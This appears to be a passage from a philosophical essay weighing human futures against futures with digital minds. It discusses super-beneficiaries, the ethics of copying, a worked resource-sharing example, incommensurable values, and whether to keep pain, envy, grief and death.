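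Participants were somewhat more likely to support changes that they expected to reduce crime, poverty and disease, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for expected benevolence. That doesn't show that people are indifferent to poverty. If they assume that kinder people would let fewer of their neighbours go hungry, expectations of more kindness and less poverty will rise and fall together, and their effects on support will be hard to separate statistically.

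The study also measured support for present-day causes, not judgements of how good a future would be. According to Raw Story's *scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), Bain recommended adding community building to policy proposals to win broader public support. A feature that increases support for a climate policy is not necessarily what makes a future worth having.

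Judging a future only by how benevolent its inhabitants are ignores what their lives are like. A village of kind people dying of plague would score well, and so would a society of machines that act warmly but feel nothing. Engineers might also build digital minds that never lie or lose their temper. Someone who judges futures only by kindness would have to prefer those minds to humanity, even if they had no music or sense of humour.

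### Minds that need little and enjoy much

Most attempts to compare possible futures count wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe nine ways digital minds might come to have such strong claims to resources.

One way the gains could be large is through the number of digital minds. If copies earn enough to pay for more hardware, as in Hanson's economy, their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

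Digital minds may also be cheap to support. They don't need food or medicine, and a virtual house costs less than a brick one. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

Digital minds could also gain from speed. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think that humanlike digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. A rich em could buy two years' worth of experience within one calendar year, which no human can do. This counts as a gain on the person-affecting view because it would benefit an em who already exists, without requiring anyone to create a new person.

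Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans can. People stop enjoying food when they are full, and they tire of most pleasures. Evolution may have made the worst human pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end a person's chance of having children, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could leave out these limits and design minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains.

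Some of the ways digital minds could have more wellbeing than humans depend on what wellbeing is. If it is getting what one wants, engineers could make a mind whose strongest wish is that there be at least fourteen stars, which is already true. Someone who finds it absurd to count this as wellbeing has to explain which wishes count, and why human wishes do. If wellbeing consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and virtue, digital minds might have deeper friendships than humans and lead blameless lives.

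Human minds could also be the wrong size to produce the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Human-sized minds would be best only if this relationship happened to change near the human scale, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

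These possibilities revive a problem Nozick posed for utilitarians in 1974. He imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but pointed out that a large enough population would have the same effect. Digital minds could be that numerous, and perhaps their lives could be that good too. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, people should give super-beneficiaries everything once they exist, and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful.

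People who reject utilitarianism face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a state pays every citizen an equal basic income, and digital minds are citizens. As they multiply, the payment falls until it is enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a human. Equal votes cause a similar problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give the most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

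The idea of superhuman bliss faces a serious objection about measurement. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, points out how hard it is to say what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. Its author suspects that the best answer would make every conscious mind's greatest pleasure equally intense. A commenter replies that researchers could copy a human brain and alter the copy in small steps, each of which clearly intensified its experience. But the commenter concedes that this might show which experience is more intense without showing by how much, and we would need to know how much to add up wellbeing.

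Experts are also doubtful. Caviola and Saad asked them what share of digital wellbeing, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for it. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Some respondents questioned whether "1,000 times" is a meaningful comparison.

The case for large gains doesn't depend on such minds. An em who enjoys her life exactly as much as a human does could still use fewer resources and run faster. The Arb Research critic rightly objects that large numbers alone don't make digital minds efficient, because a billion of them that each used as much as a human would get no more from a given resource. They would be more efficient if each needed less than a human, which Shulman and Bostrom call plausible, but the critic finds little evidence for this in their paper.

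### Whether copies add anything

Anyone adding up the wellbeing of digital minds has to know how many there are. One AI model running on one group of chips might talk to people as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, would count a hundred minds because he counts the roles they fill in people's lives, while someone counting running systems would find one. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. But he defines them by visible traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything, so his figures can't be used directly in a sum of wellbeing.

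Copies make counting harder. To test whether they add value, the physicist Adrian Kent, in *Replication Ethics* (2017), imagines several 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Doctors can scan them and let them live on as ems in a rich virtual world sealed off from the outside. They can either run many different people once each, or run one of them, Alice, many times. Every run of Alice's life would be identical in every detail, and no Alice would know about the others.

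If each life has the same value and values add up, a thousand runs of Alice are worth as much as a thousand different people. They also take fewer resources, since the doctors need only one scan. Kent describes two intuitions against valuing them equally. One, replication futility, is that running Alice's life again adds nothing. The weaker one, replication inferiority, is that a thousand runs of Alice are worth less than a thousand different people. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different individuals.

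The usual reason to value extra units less doesn't explain this feeling. People care less about their eleventh orange because they have already had ten, but Alice doesn't remember any earlier run. Some people may think it unfair to give Alice a thousand lives and everyone else none.

A stronger argument that copying is futile comes from functionalism. If experience depends only on how information is processed, then perhaps two identical runs produce one set of experiences, not two. This would be a problem for people who expect vast gains from copying, since functionalism is also a main reason to think that ems are conscious.

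Suffering is a good test of futility. Suppose Alice's virtual life were one long torture and had already run once. Few people would feel free to run it again on the grounds that this would add nothing. Unless there is a reason to treat happy and miserable lives differently, this counts against the claim that happy repetitions are worthless. It is less of a problem for replication inferiority, which allows the second run to matter.

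Kent adds that a tiny difference can't make a copy much more valuable. If an identical run of Alice's life adds no value, a run in which she briefly sees a slightly different shade of red can add hardly any. One would then need a measure of how different two lives must be for both to count fully. Kent worries that, by such a measure, some existing human lives might be too alike, and the lives of worker ants almost certainly would be.

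Most of the copying in Hanson's economy would not be replication in this sense, because copies of one programmer who were working on different projects would have different experiences and different friends. A thousand such copies would still be less varied than a thousand people with different origins, which matters to anyone who counts variety as a separate good.

### A comparison with invented numbers

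Suppose that eight billion humans each have a life worth 1 unit, and that extra resources wouldn't make their lives better. All the available resources could instead run 800 billion digital minds, whose lives would also be worth 1 unit each if they are conscious. There is a 50% chance that all of them are conscious and a 50% chance that none are. One percent of the resources is enough to keep every human living as well as before. In billions of units, the options compare as follows:

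| Policy | If digital minds are conscious | If they are not | Expected total | For humans now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Full replacement | 800 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 1% for humans, the rest for digital minds | 792 + 8 = 800 | 8 | 396 + 8 = 404 | 8 |

On the total view, full replacement is fifty times as good as keeping only humans, but on a person-affecting view it scores zero, because only the eight billion humans count. Sharing is as good as full replacement if digital minds are conscious and better if they aren't. Anyone who accepts these numbers should therefore prefer sharing to full replacement, whichever view they hold.

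But on the total view, this depends on how many digital minds the human share could have supported. Let *N* be the number of digital minds, in billions, that all the resources could run. Full replacement is then worth 0.5*N*, and sharing is worth 0.5 × 0.99*N* + 8. Sharing is better only if 8 is more than 0.005*N*, so *N* must be below 1,600. If the resources could support 2,000 billion digital minds, full replacement would be worth 1,000 billion units and sharing 998 billion, so on the total view it would be better to end humanity for a gain of 0.2%.

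The threshold assumes that humans go on needing 1% of the resources. It rises with *N* if civilisation reaches more stars, because humans then need a smaller share, but it stays the same if *N* grows because each digital mind needs fewer resources. The comparison depends on how many digital minds could live on what one human uses. At 1,600 billion that number is two, each with an even chance of being conscious. At the ratio of 120 to one that Shulman and Bostrom imagine, the total view would favour the human only if the chance of digital consciousness were below 1 in 120. Doubts about whether machines feel anything therefore give humans little protection on the total view if digital minds come to need few resources.

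The digital minds could also be miserable. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the typical respondent expected the overall wellbeing of digital minds to be slightly positive, but 20% expected it to be negative. If there were a one-in-five chance that conscious digital lives would be worth −1 instead of 1, the expected value of full replacement would fall from 400 billion to 240 billion, and sharing would remain better unless the resources could support more than about 2,700 billion digital minds.

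Expected totals also don't show how badly full replacement could go. In the example, it has an even chance of leaving a universe in which nobody feels anything. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes a smaller version of the mistake of wrongly attributing feelings to digital minds, in which people treat too many AI systems as having welfare and divert essential resources from vulnerable humans and animals. Someone who weighs losses against gains but gives extra weight to avoiding the worst result could reject full replacement even when its expected total is higher.

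Shulman and Bostrom think that few people will accept a strict person-affecting view, because it seems to imply that there is no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The Arb Research critic replies that this conflates the claim that creating happy people is neutral with the claim that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Someone who accepts only the first claim could want to protect future people from floods and still see no reason to create 800 billion digital minds.

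But a person-affecting view protects humans less well once the digital minds exist, because they are then particular people whose lives can go better or worse. If the human share could pay for digital minds to run faster, and enough of them would benefit, a person-affecting view that adds up gains and losses could favour taking that share from humans. Nicholas Agar anticipates this problem in an argument that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. He thinks humans have a moral reason not to create beings whose claims would be stronger than their own.

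### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which each side gives up little to avoid the risk of losing everything. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it may be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because an economy of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's.

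The figure of 99.99% follows from the size of the share, but the figure of 90% doesn't. The Arb Research critic complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90%, and supposes they mean that extra wealth does people less and less good. That may be true of food and houses, but the critic points out that Bostrom had earlier suggested people in such a world might invent expensive new ways of reaching very high wellbeing. The compromise doesn't depend on the exact figure. If 0.01% gave humans only half the benefit of having everything, they would still have good reason to accept it over an even chance of getting nothing.

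Under the compromise, a strict believer in the total view would have to accept a slightly lower total whenever the share set aside for humans could do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom answer that nobody should be so sure of one moral theory. Some ways of handling moral uncertainty would still give everything to the super-beneficiaries, because the possible gain is so large. But Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans, even if it would probably be better not to.

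Such an agreement would be harder to keep than to reach, since digital minds would eventually outnumber and outthink the humans it protects. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and to design their successors to do the same. They admit that it may be wrong to engineer someone's consent in advance. They reply that programmers must give a digital mind some preferences, so there is no neutral default, and that a mild respect for humans need not conflict with anything else it wants. This defence is stronger for designing minds to accept a small concession than it would be for designing them to accept a life of servitude.

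Some of the protections might not favour humans unfairly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely limit how many babies each person could make, so they could limit copying too. If a human could duplicate herself before an election, the law might make her divide her one vote among the copies, and the same rule could apply to ems. The Arb Research critic makes a similar point about income. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that other citizens don't receive, and few people call this discrimination, so a state could pay humans more than ems because humans need more to live.

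However, even a very rich human minority might have little control and live under laws that others wrote. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) suggests that humans would be unlikely to keep much autonomy if society allocated resources to super-beneficiaries on utilitarian grounds. Anyone who considers people's power to direct their own history part of humanity would have to count its loss in the comparison, and more wealth wouldn't obviously make up for it.

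### Futures that nobody can rank

The calculations so far measure human and digital lives in a single unit, but many philosophers doubt that all values share one. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) distinguishes several ideas that people often confuse. Two values may have no common unit, so we can't say that fairness is worth 20 units more than pleasure. A gain in one value may be unable to make up for a loss in another. Or two things may not be comparable at all.

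None of these ideas implies the others. People can rank things without a unit, as when they put a list of priorities in order. The better choice can also involve a loss that nothing makes up for. Chang gives the example of a thrilling job in a city far from one's friends. Exciting work and friendship may not substitute for each other, so something is lost either way, but one choice may still be better overall. Similarly, even if nothing would ever replace human music, refusing every future without it could still be a mistake.

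Sometimes neither choice seems better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. The two careers can't be exactly equal, because even a slightly improved legal career would not be better than the musical one. Parfit said the same of Einstein and Bach.

The same may be true of whole futures. A person might compare a long and happy human future without digital minds to one in which ems fill many planets but no longer have bodies or childhoods, and find neither better. Adding one more happy planet of ems would improve the second future but might not make it better than the first.

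Chang thinks that such options can be "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to have been exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hack, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart was clearly more creative than the hack. Chang argues that if Mozart can be compared with one sculptor, he can also be compared with that sculptor's neighbours, because the difference between them is so small. Mozart must therefore be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

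Other philosophers explain these cases differently. Some think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that hard cases are borderline ones. Others think that either one option is better or the two are equal, but people don't know which is true.

None of these explanations supports the no-loss view. If two futures are on a par, the one that has lost part of humanity is not worse. If the comparison is vague or unknown, nobody is entitled to say that this future is definitely worse. A principle against giving up a thing when people can't compare it with what they would get would forbid both choices, because refusing to create the digital minds also gives up something that they can't compare. On the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two things are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one, so parity would permit people either to keep humanity as it is or to change it.

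Parity also has limits, since Mozart may be on a par with Michelangelo but not with the hack. If the digital future kept getting better, it might eventually become clearly better than the human one, unless the part of humanity it had lost was superior to everything gained. In the invented example, people could then reasonably choose either policy across a wide range of digital populations, with no exact point, such as 1,600 billion digital minds, at which the human share stopped being worth keeping.

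This freedom carries a risk when people choose more than once. The lawyer with the slightly better career could become a clarinettist and later return to law in the original, slightly worse job. Each move would be reasonable, but she would end up worse off than if she had never moved. A society that traded parts of humanity for gains it couldn't rank, and then traded again, could make the same mistake unless it compared each new option with everything it had already given up.

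## Whether to keep pain, envy, grief and death

Most of the trades considered so far would mean losing something people love, such as music or friendship. But humanity also includes pain, envy, grief and death. Many people would gladly lose these, and engineers could build digital minds without any of them. Anyone who refuses to lose any part of humanity has to say whether the refusal covers these too.

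### Envy and the rest of the package

Cohen asked whether he would want genetic engineers to eliminate envy. He answered that he would not want to eliminate all of humanity's bad features. He conjectured that this was partly because they belong to "the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". The argument has four premises:

1. Human beings are valuable as the particular kind of creature they are.
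2. Their bad traits help to make them that kind of creature.
3. Removing those traits would therefore replace something valuable with something else, even if the replacement were better.
4. By the conservative bias, people have some reason not to make such a replacement.

It follows that people have some reason to keep some of their bad traits, but not necessarily each one. A man who would hate to lose all his old furniture can still throw out the chair that hurts his back. To defend envy, Cohen would have to show that it matters more to the package of human traits than the chair does to the room. His difficulty is that people could use the same argument to remove every bad trait in turn, with no obvious point at which to stop.

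History offers some evidence about how much the package of human traits can change. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, by Pugh and colleagues, cites Steven Pinker's case that people have become much less violent over the centuries. Few people regret this, and people still cherish humanity. However, the decline may owe more to courts and police than to any change in human nature. If so, people behave better but their underlying traits are the same.

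Pugh and colleagues also describe a man, Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. Anger management and psychotherapy have not helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. Charles gives up one existing thing, his envy, to save another that he values far more, his marriage, and Cohen's own bias seems to favour the drug.

The philosopher Robert Adams thought that people whose lives are good have reason to prefer them to better lives that would be "too thoroughly different" in their projects, friendships and attachments. By this standard, losing his envy would not change Charles's life too much, because he would still have the same wife and much the same plans.

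An em copied from Charles would inherit his envy and could make the same choice. But an AI that has never envied anyone has no envy to preserve, and the package argument gives its designers no reason to add any. The argument counts against AI without envy only if such AI would replace the creatures who have the whole package.

### Wholes worth more than their parts

A bad trait might also be worth keeping because something good depends on it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and awareness by itself each have little value, but that someone's awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal.

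This suggests a test for removing a bad trait, which is whether the harm it does is greater than the value other things would lose without it. Suppose that the love in a woman's life is worth 60 units and her grief does 10 units of harm. Suppose also that the two together add another 40, because her love is deeper if she would mourn the person she loves. Her life is then worth 90 with grief and 60 without it, so she should keep the grief. If the combination added only 5, her life would be worth 55 with grief, and she would be better off without it. The numbers are invented, but people who disagree about grief need to settle whether the value it adds to love is greater than the harm it does.

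Grief may well pass this test. If a man learned that his wife had died and felt nothing, his friends would wonder whether he had loved her. Cohen's idea of cherishing also implies that the man should see a reason to regret her death, but he can see that reason without being miserable for years.

George Bonanno and colleagues studied 205 older people from before the death of a husband or wife until 18 months afterwards (*Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, 2002). Nearly half had few symptoms of depression at any point, and they did not seem to have had worse marriages than the others. This suggests that love could survive the loss of grief's most disabling effects. The study doesn't show what love would be like with no grief at all, because many of the people with few symptoms still felt pangs of longing.

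For an em, the timing of a choice to delete or reduce grief would matter. A mother whose son's last backup had failed could delete her grief that evening, and by morning she might have no wish to look at his letters. She would give up much less if she waited five years and then reduced a pain that still kept her from working.

Envy does worse on the test. Aristotle distinguished it from emulation. Both are painful feelings about another person's success, but emulation makes someone want to earn the same success, while envy makes them want the other person not to have it. Most of what people would miss about envy, such as the ambition it seems to inspire, may come from emulation. If engineers could separate the two, they could remove envy with little loss. Otherwise, the lost ambition would count against removing it.

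Moore denied that his principle justifies keeping suffering in the world for the sake of compassion, which is admirable but needs suffering to respond to. People can pity imaginary suffering, as they do at a tragedy, and he thought pity for real suffering never makes the whole situation good. A digital society could therefore keep *King Lear* and the capacity to be moved by it without anyone being in agony. But minds that had never suffered might not understand the play.

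### An offer to remove pain

Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide* is about whether humans should let someone else take their pain away. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die, and they believe that this is right. The Superhappies have rid themselves of pain and are horrified that the other two species haven't. They are also far more advanced, and they propose a compromise:

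- The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children become conscious.
- Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour, make art that humans like and learn to want more complex pleasures, provided that their total pleasure did not fall significantly.
- To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would both have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious.

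The human captain, Akon, points out that the Superhappies feel pain when they sense the pain of others, and suggests that they must therefore think some pain is worth having. Their envoy replies that they have a general ability to share feelings and never saw a need to make an exception for pain. If they met a species they couldn't cure, they would replace their sympathetic pain with an urge to relieve suffering. It is hard to say whether this would still be compassion. A nurse who calmly wants her patients to recover may help them more than one who suffers with them, but some patients would feel less understood.

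The envoy's better argument is about children. Adults may have theories about why pain gives life meaning, but a child with a broken finger has no such theory and only wants the pain to stop. One reader of the story proposed turning pain off by default and letting adults turn it on. This would answer the envoy's argument and respect adults who value pain, though probably few of them would turn it on.

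Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "normal" ending, humanity accepts the bargain. In the "true" ending, a crew member stuns Akon, and the others blow up a human colony's star to cut the aliens' only route to the rest of humanity. The Superhappies can still rescue the Babyeater children, but most of the colony's fifteen billion people die. The ship's pilot ends their final report with "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

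According to the *Three Worlds Collide* page on Tropedia, a fan-written wiki, Yudkowsky considers the ending that kills billions the good one, but many readers preferred the other. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, on the similar wiki All The Tropes, argues that his plot undermines his message. It says people usually fear a life of pure pleasure because they imagine someone alone with an electrode in his brain, whereas the story's Superhappies have friends, create new things, explore the universe and are delighted to meet strangers. Other readers thought that a painless life, even with a strange diet, was not bad enough to justify fifteen billion deaths.

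These readers weighed the loss of pain against the story's alternative, mass killing, and their verdict is reasonable. But it doesn't show that pain is worthless, because someone could think humanity would lose something important with its pain and still refuse to kill one person to keep it.

The story also makes the change look easier than it might be. One commenter argued that the Superhappies couldn't remove negative feelings and leave everything else alone. Without shame and guilt, people might treat one another worse, so the aliens would have to remove aggression too, then repair whatever that damaged. After enough repairs, the result would be more Superhappy than human. A trait can therefore support other traits in practice, besides adding to their value as Moore argued. The commenter thought humans would keep more of themselves if they controlled the changes, presumably because they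 could stop or reverse one that went wrong.

### Warnings that don't hurt

The philosopher David Pearce wants humanity to do for itself, and for other animals, roughly what the Superhappies offered. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he published online in 1995, he calls for the use of biotechnology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. His case can be set out in four steps:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever feels it.
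2. It is useful mainly because it warns and motivates.
3. Differences between pleasant states could also warn and motivate.
4. Once people can safely replace suffering with such differences, they should.

Pearce calls these differences "gradients of bliss". A woman who touched a hot stove would feel her happiness drop from superb to good, and she would pull her hand away to feel superb again.

One objection is that a mild signal is easy to ignore. Someone with an injured shoulder keeps it still because moving it is agony. If he felt only a mild signal, he might forget the injury and hurt the shoulder again. A more modest proposal would halve every pain, turning an 8 out of 10 into a 4 and a 4 into a 2. The worst injuries would still hurt the most, but no one would feel pain above a 5 on the present scale.

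The injuries of people born unable to feel pain show how much protection pain gives. In *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain*, James Cox and colleagues (2006) examined six such children from three families in northern Pakistan. A mutation had disabled a channel that their nerve cells needed to send pain signals. The children were of normal intelligence and could feel touch, warmth and pressure. All of them had injured their lips or tongue by biting, and most had had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed at the time. Before the study, Cox and colleagues had heard of a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer, and who died at about 14 after jumping off a roof.

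These cases are strong evidence against switching pain off without replacing it. They are weaker evidence against Pearce's proposal, because he would replace pain with another signal, which the children did not have.

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, is closer to what he has in mind. Doctors became curious about her at 66, after a hand operation that most patients find very painful. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took nothing stronger than paracetamol. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced her hip because of severe arthritis that had never hurt. Hot chilli peppers gave her only a "pleasant glow".

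In *Microdeletion in a FAAH Pseudogene Identified in a Patient with High Anandamide Concentrations and Pain Insensitivity* (2019), Abdella Habib and colleagues traced Cameron's condition to her genes. The FAAH enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that reduces pain and anxiety. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active, and is also missing part of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. As a result, she has unusually high levels of anandamide. She got the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

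Cameron has had a career and a family, and she has strong political opinions, so a person can apparently feel very little pain or anxiety and still care about things. But she has often burned or cut herself without feeling it, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. She also reports memory lapses. She is only one person, and her biology may be hard to imitate. In a 2012 trial by Huggins and colleagues, a drug that blocks FAAH did no better than a placebo against pain from knee arthritis.

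An em could restore a damaged virtual body from a backup, so she would need pain much less than Cameron does. Even an em who controlled an expensive robot could rely on automatic reflexes to protect it. The case for removing bodily pain is therefore much stronger for digital minds than for biological ones, and an AI that never had pain would lack little more than a warning of damage.

Remorse is a better counterexample to Pearce's second step. Suppose a man betrays a friend and feels only slightly less blissful than usual. He may apologise and make amends, but his friend could reasonably doubt that he has understood what he did. Remorse is part of taking a betrayal seriously, as well as a warning not to do it again. A supporter of Pearce can reply that the man could fully understand the betrayal without agony. The two sides may agree about toothache and still disagree about remorse, grief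 and compassion, where suffering seems a fitting response to something bad.

Cohen's politics complicate his defence of the package. He put justice above the conservative bias and, as an egalitarian, wanted to reduce the effect of luck on how people's lives go. Pugh and colleagues infer that he should support even strong forms of genetic enhancement for people born with fewer talents. A tendency to pain or depression is also partly a matter of genetic luck, as Cameron's good luck shows. So Cohen may have had reason, on grounds of justice, to reduce suffering in people who inherited the strongest tendency to it, even if he would have regretted the change to human nature.

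### Dying, and being unable to die

Death differs from the other three because it destroys the person who has it. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that death is usually an evil but that living forever would be intolerable. He took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drank an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything has come to bore her. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams argued roughly as follows:

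1. People have reason to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a novel, which don't depend on assuming that they will be alive anyway.
2. If a person's character stays the same forever, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone with that character, and she will be bored.
3. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, the later life may be hers, but it will not be one that she now has reason to look forward to.
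4. Endless life is therefore undesirable in either case.

John Martin Fischer (1994) disputes the second step in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*. Some pleasures lose their appeal once people have had them. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can, for example, may have no wish to climb it again. Other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable. People tire of them if they have them constantly, but the appetite comes back, and Fischer sees no reason why a well-spaced mixture of them would stop being worth having. He adds that ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living, so it would be unfair to demand that an endless life contain none.

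The third step is also doubtful. A ten-year-old girl who could see her life at sixty, with its gardening and committee meetings, might find it dull, but she still has reason to want to reach it. If each change grows out of what she cared about before, she can want the whole series of changes without already wanting everything in it.

Digital minds could also avoid tedium in ways that Makropulos couldn't. An em could erase her memory of a favourite symphony every century and hear it as if for the first time, though if she forgets enough of her life, she may lose the continuity that made survival worth wanting. She could also remove her capacity for boredom, but on Yudkowsky's view that could help to ruin the future.

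Williams's argument is about life without end, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that eighty years are better than a thousand. Pugh and colleagues find nothing special about the present lifespan, and note that for most of history most people lived substantially less than forty years. Makropulos could also choose to die, as could an em who can switch herself off for good. A society could therefore abolish ageing and compulsory death while allowing its members to die when they choose. Even if mortality gives life some of its shape, people could keep part of that benefit by deciding when to die.

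Longer lives might still change what people care about, and Agar applies his warning about enhancement to them too. Davies doesn't find the warning plausible in this case, because the changes Agar predicts from stopping ageing wouldn't alter people's core motivations.

Death also benefits other people by removing dictators and making room for new people. Without it, a digital society might fill up with powerful minds who never retire. But these benefits are instrumental. The society would not need death to secure them if it could do so by limiting terms of office, breaking up old fortunes and reserving some of its hardware for newcomers.

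### Which traits people would change

In the four studies reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve particular traits. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with other people, than less fundamental ones such as memory. Very few wanted a drug that would make them kinder or more empathetic.

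Moral objections don't seem to explain this reluctance. Participants who found an enhancement morally unacceptable were more likely to want it banned, but moral judgements did not predict whether people would take the drug themselves. When an advertising slogan suggested that a drug would let people be who they really were, rather than more than they were, participants became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones.

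The results fit Cohen's idea that people value their own central features because those features are theirs. They also show that people have no fixed view of which changes would replace them and which would bring out who they already are. In Bain and colleagues' studies, by contrast, people's support for social changes depended on whether they expected those changes to make society kinder. People may want humanity to become kinder without wanting to take a pill that would make them kinder themselves. Neither set of studies included questions about losing pain or grief, which someone with chronic pain would probably answer differently from a healthy student.

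Someone who holds the no-loss view could avoid defending envy by saying that only the valuable parts of humanity must be kept. But then they have to decide whether grief is valuable, and if they do so by comparing the harm it does with what it adds to love, they are weighing losses against gains. Death creates a further problem because people are parts of humanity too, so a view that protected both human mortality and every human being would contradict itself.

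The table applies the no-loss view in its broadest form, in which it protects every human trait:

| Trait | No-loss view | Conservative bias | Weighing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Keep it, even where a harmless alarm would work as well | Some reason to keep it in those who have it, which relief from severe suffering can outweigh | Remove it once something else can warn and motivate as well |
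| Envy | Keep it, even when it destroys marriages | A weak reason to keep it, and none to build it into new minds | Remove it if ambition and a sense of fairness can survive without it |
| Grief | Keep it, including grief that never eases | Keep the capacity, because people who cherish something regret its loss | Keep as much as love depends on and relieve the rest |
| Death | Keep it as a human trait, at the cost of losing every human being | Prevent it where possible, because it destroys valuable people who already exist | End ageing if the social costs are manageable, and let people choose when to die |

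## Choosing when any course may lose something for good

The losses compared so far have mostly been certain. But people deciding about digital minds will know only that a policy might cause humanity to lose its music, its variety or its control over the future. Refusing the policy would also be risky, because even if nobody ever built a digital mind, an engineered plague could kill everyone, and languages and ways of life would keep disappearing. Anyone who wants to forbid such losses has to say what chance of them is acceptable.

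### Forbidding a chance

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises this problem for the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. In the paper's example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, and the only way to save the victims is to kill him. An absolutist might permit killing the skier if he intends the deaths and forbid it if he doesn't, but a rescuer can't be sure what he intends.

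Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to any view on which one consideration outranks every amount of another. Applied to the loss of part of humanity, a ban could take three forms:

1. It could forbid every act with any chance of causing the loss. Almost every act has some chance, including passing a law against digital minds, so nothing would be permitted.
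2. It could forbid only acts that are certain to cause the loss. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban would never apply.
3. It could forbid acts whose chance of causing the loss is above a threshold, such as 1%.

The threshold can give conflicting verdicts when people act more than once. Suppose a society considers two independent steps, each with a 0.6% chance of ending the human capacity for deep friendship. Each step is allowed, whether or not the society takes the other. But the chance that friendship survives both is 0.994 × 0.994, or about 98.8%, so taking both carries a risk of about 1.2%, which the ban forbids.

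Huemer finds the same problem in Parfit's Perfectionism. If a chance of producing a masterpiece counts only above some threshold, the view gives conflicting advice. A donor with $20,000 could give two struggling artists the $10,000 each needs, or give the money to the poor. Each artist's chance is just below the threshold, so each gift, considered alone, should go to the poor. But their combined chance is above the threshold, so no amount of poverty relief could outweigh supporting both. If every chance counted, however small, all charity would go to training artists, since almost anyone might produce a masterpiece.

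### Ways to keep an absolute ban

An absolutist could apply the threshold to everything a society does over time. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts, because even extremely careful juries would almost certainly convict an innocent person over millions of trials.

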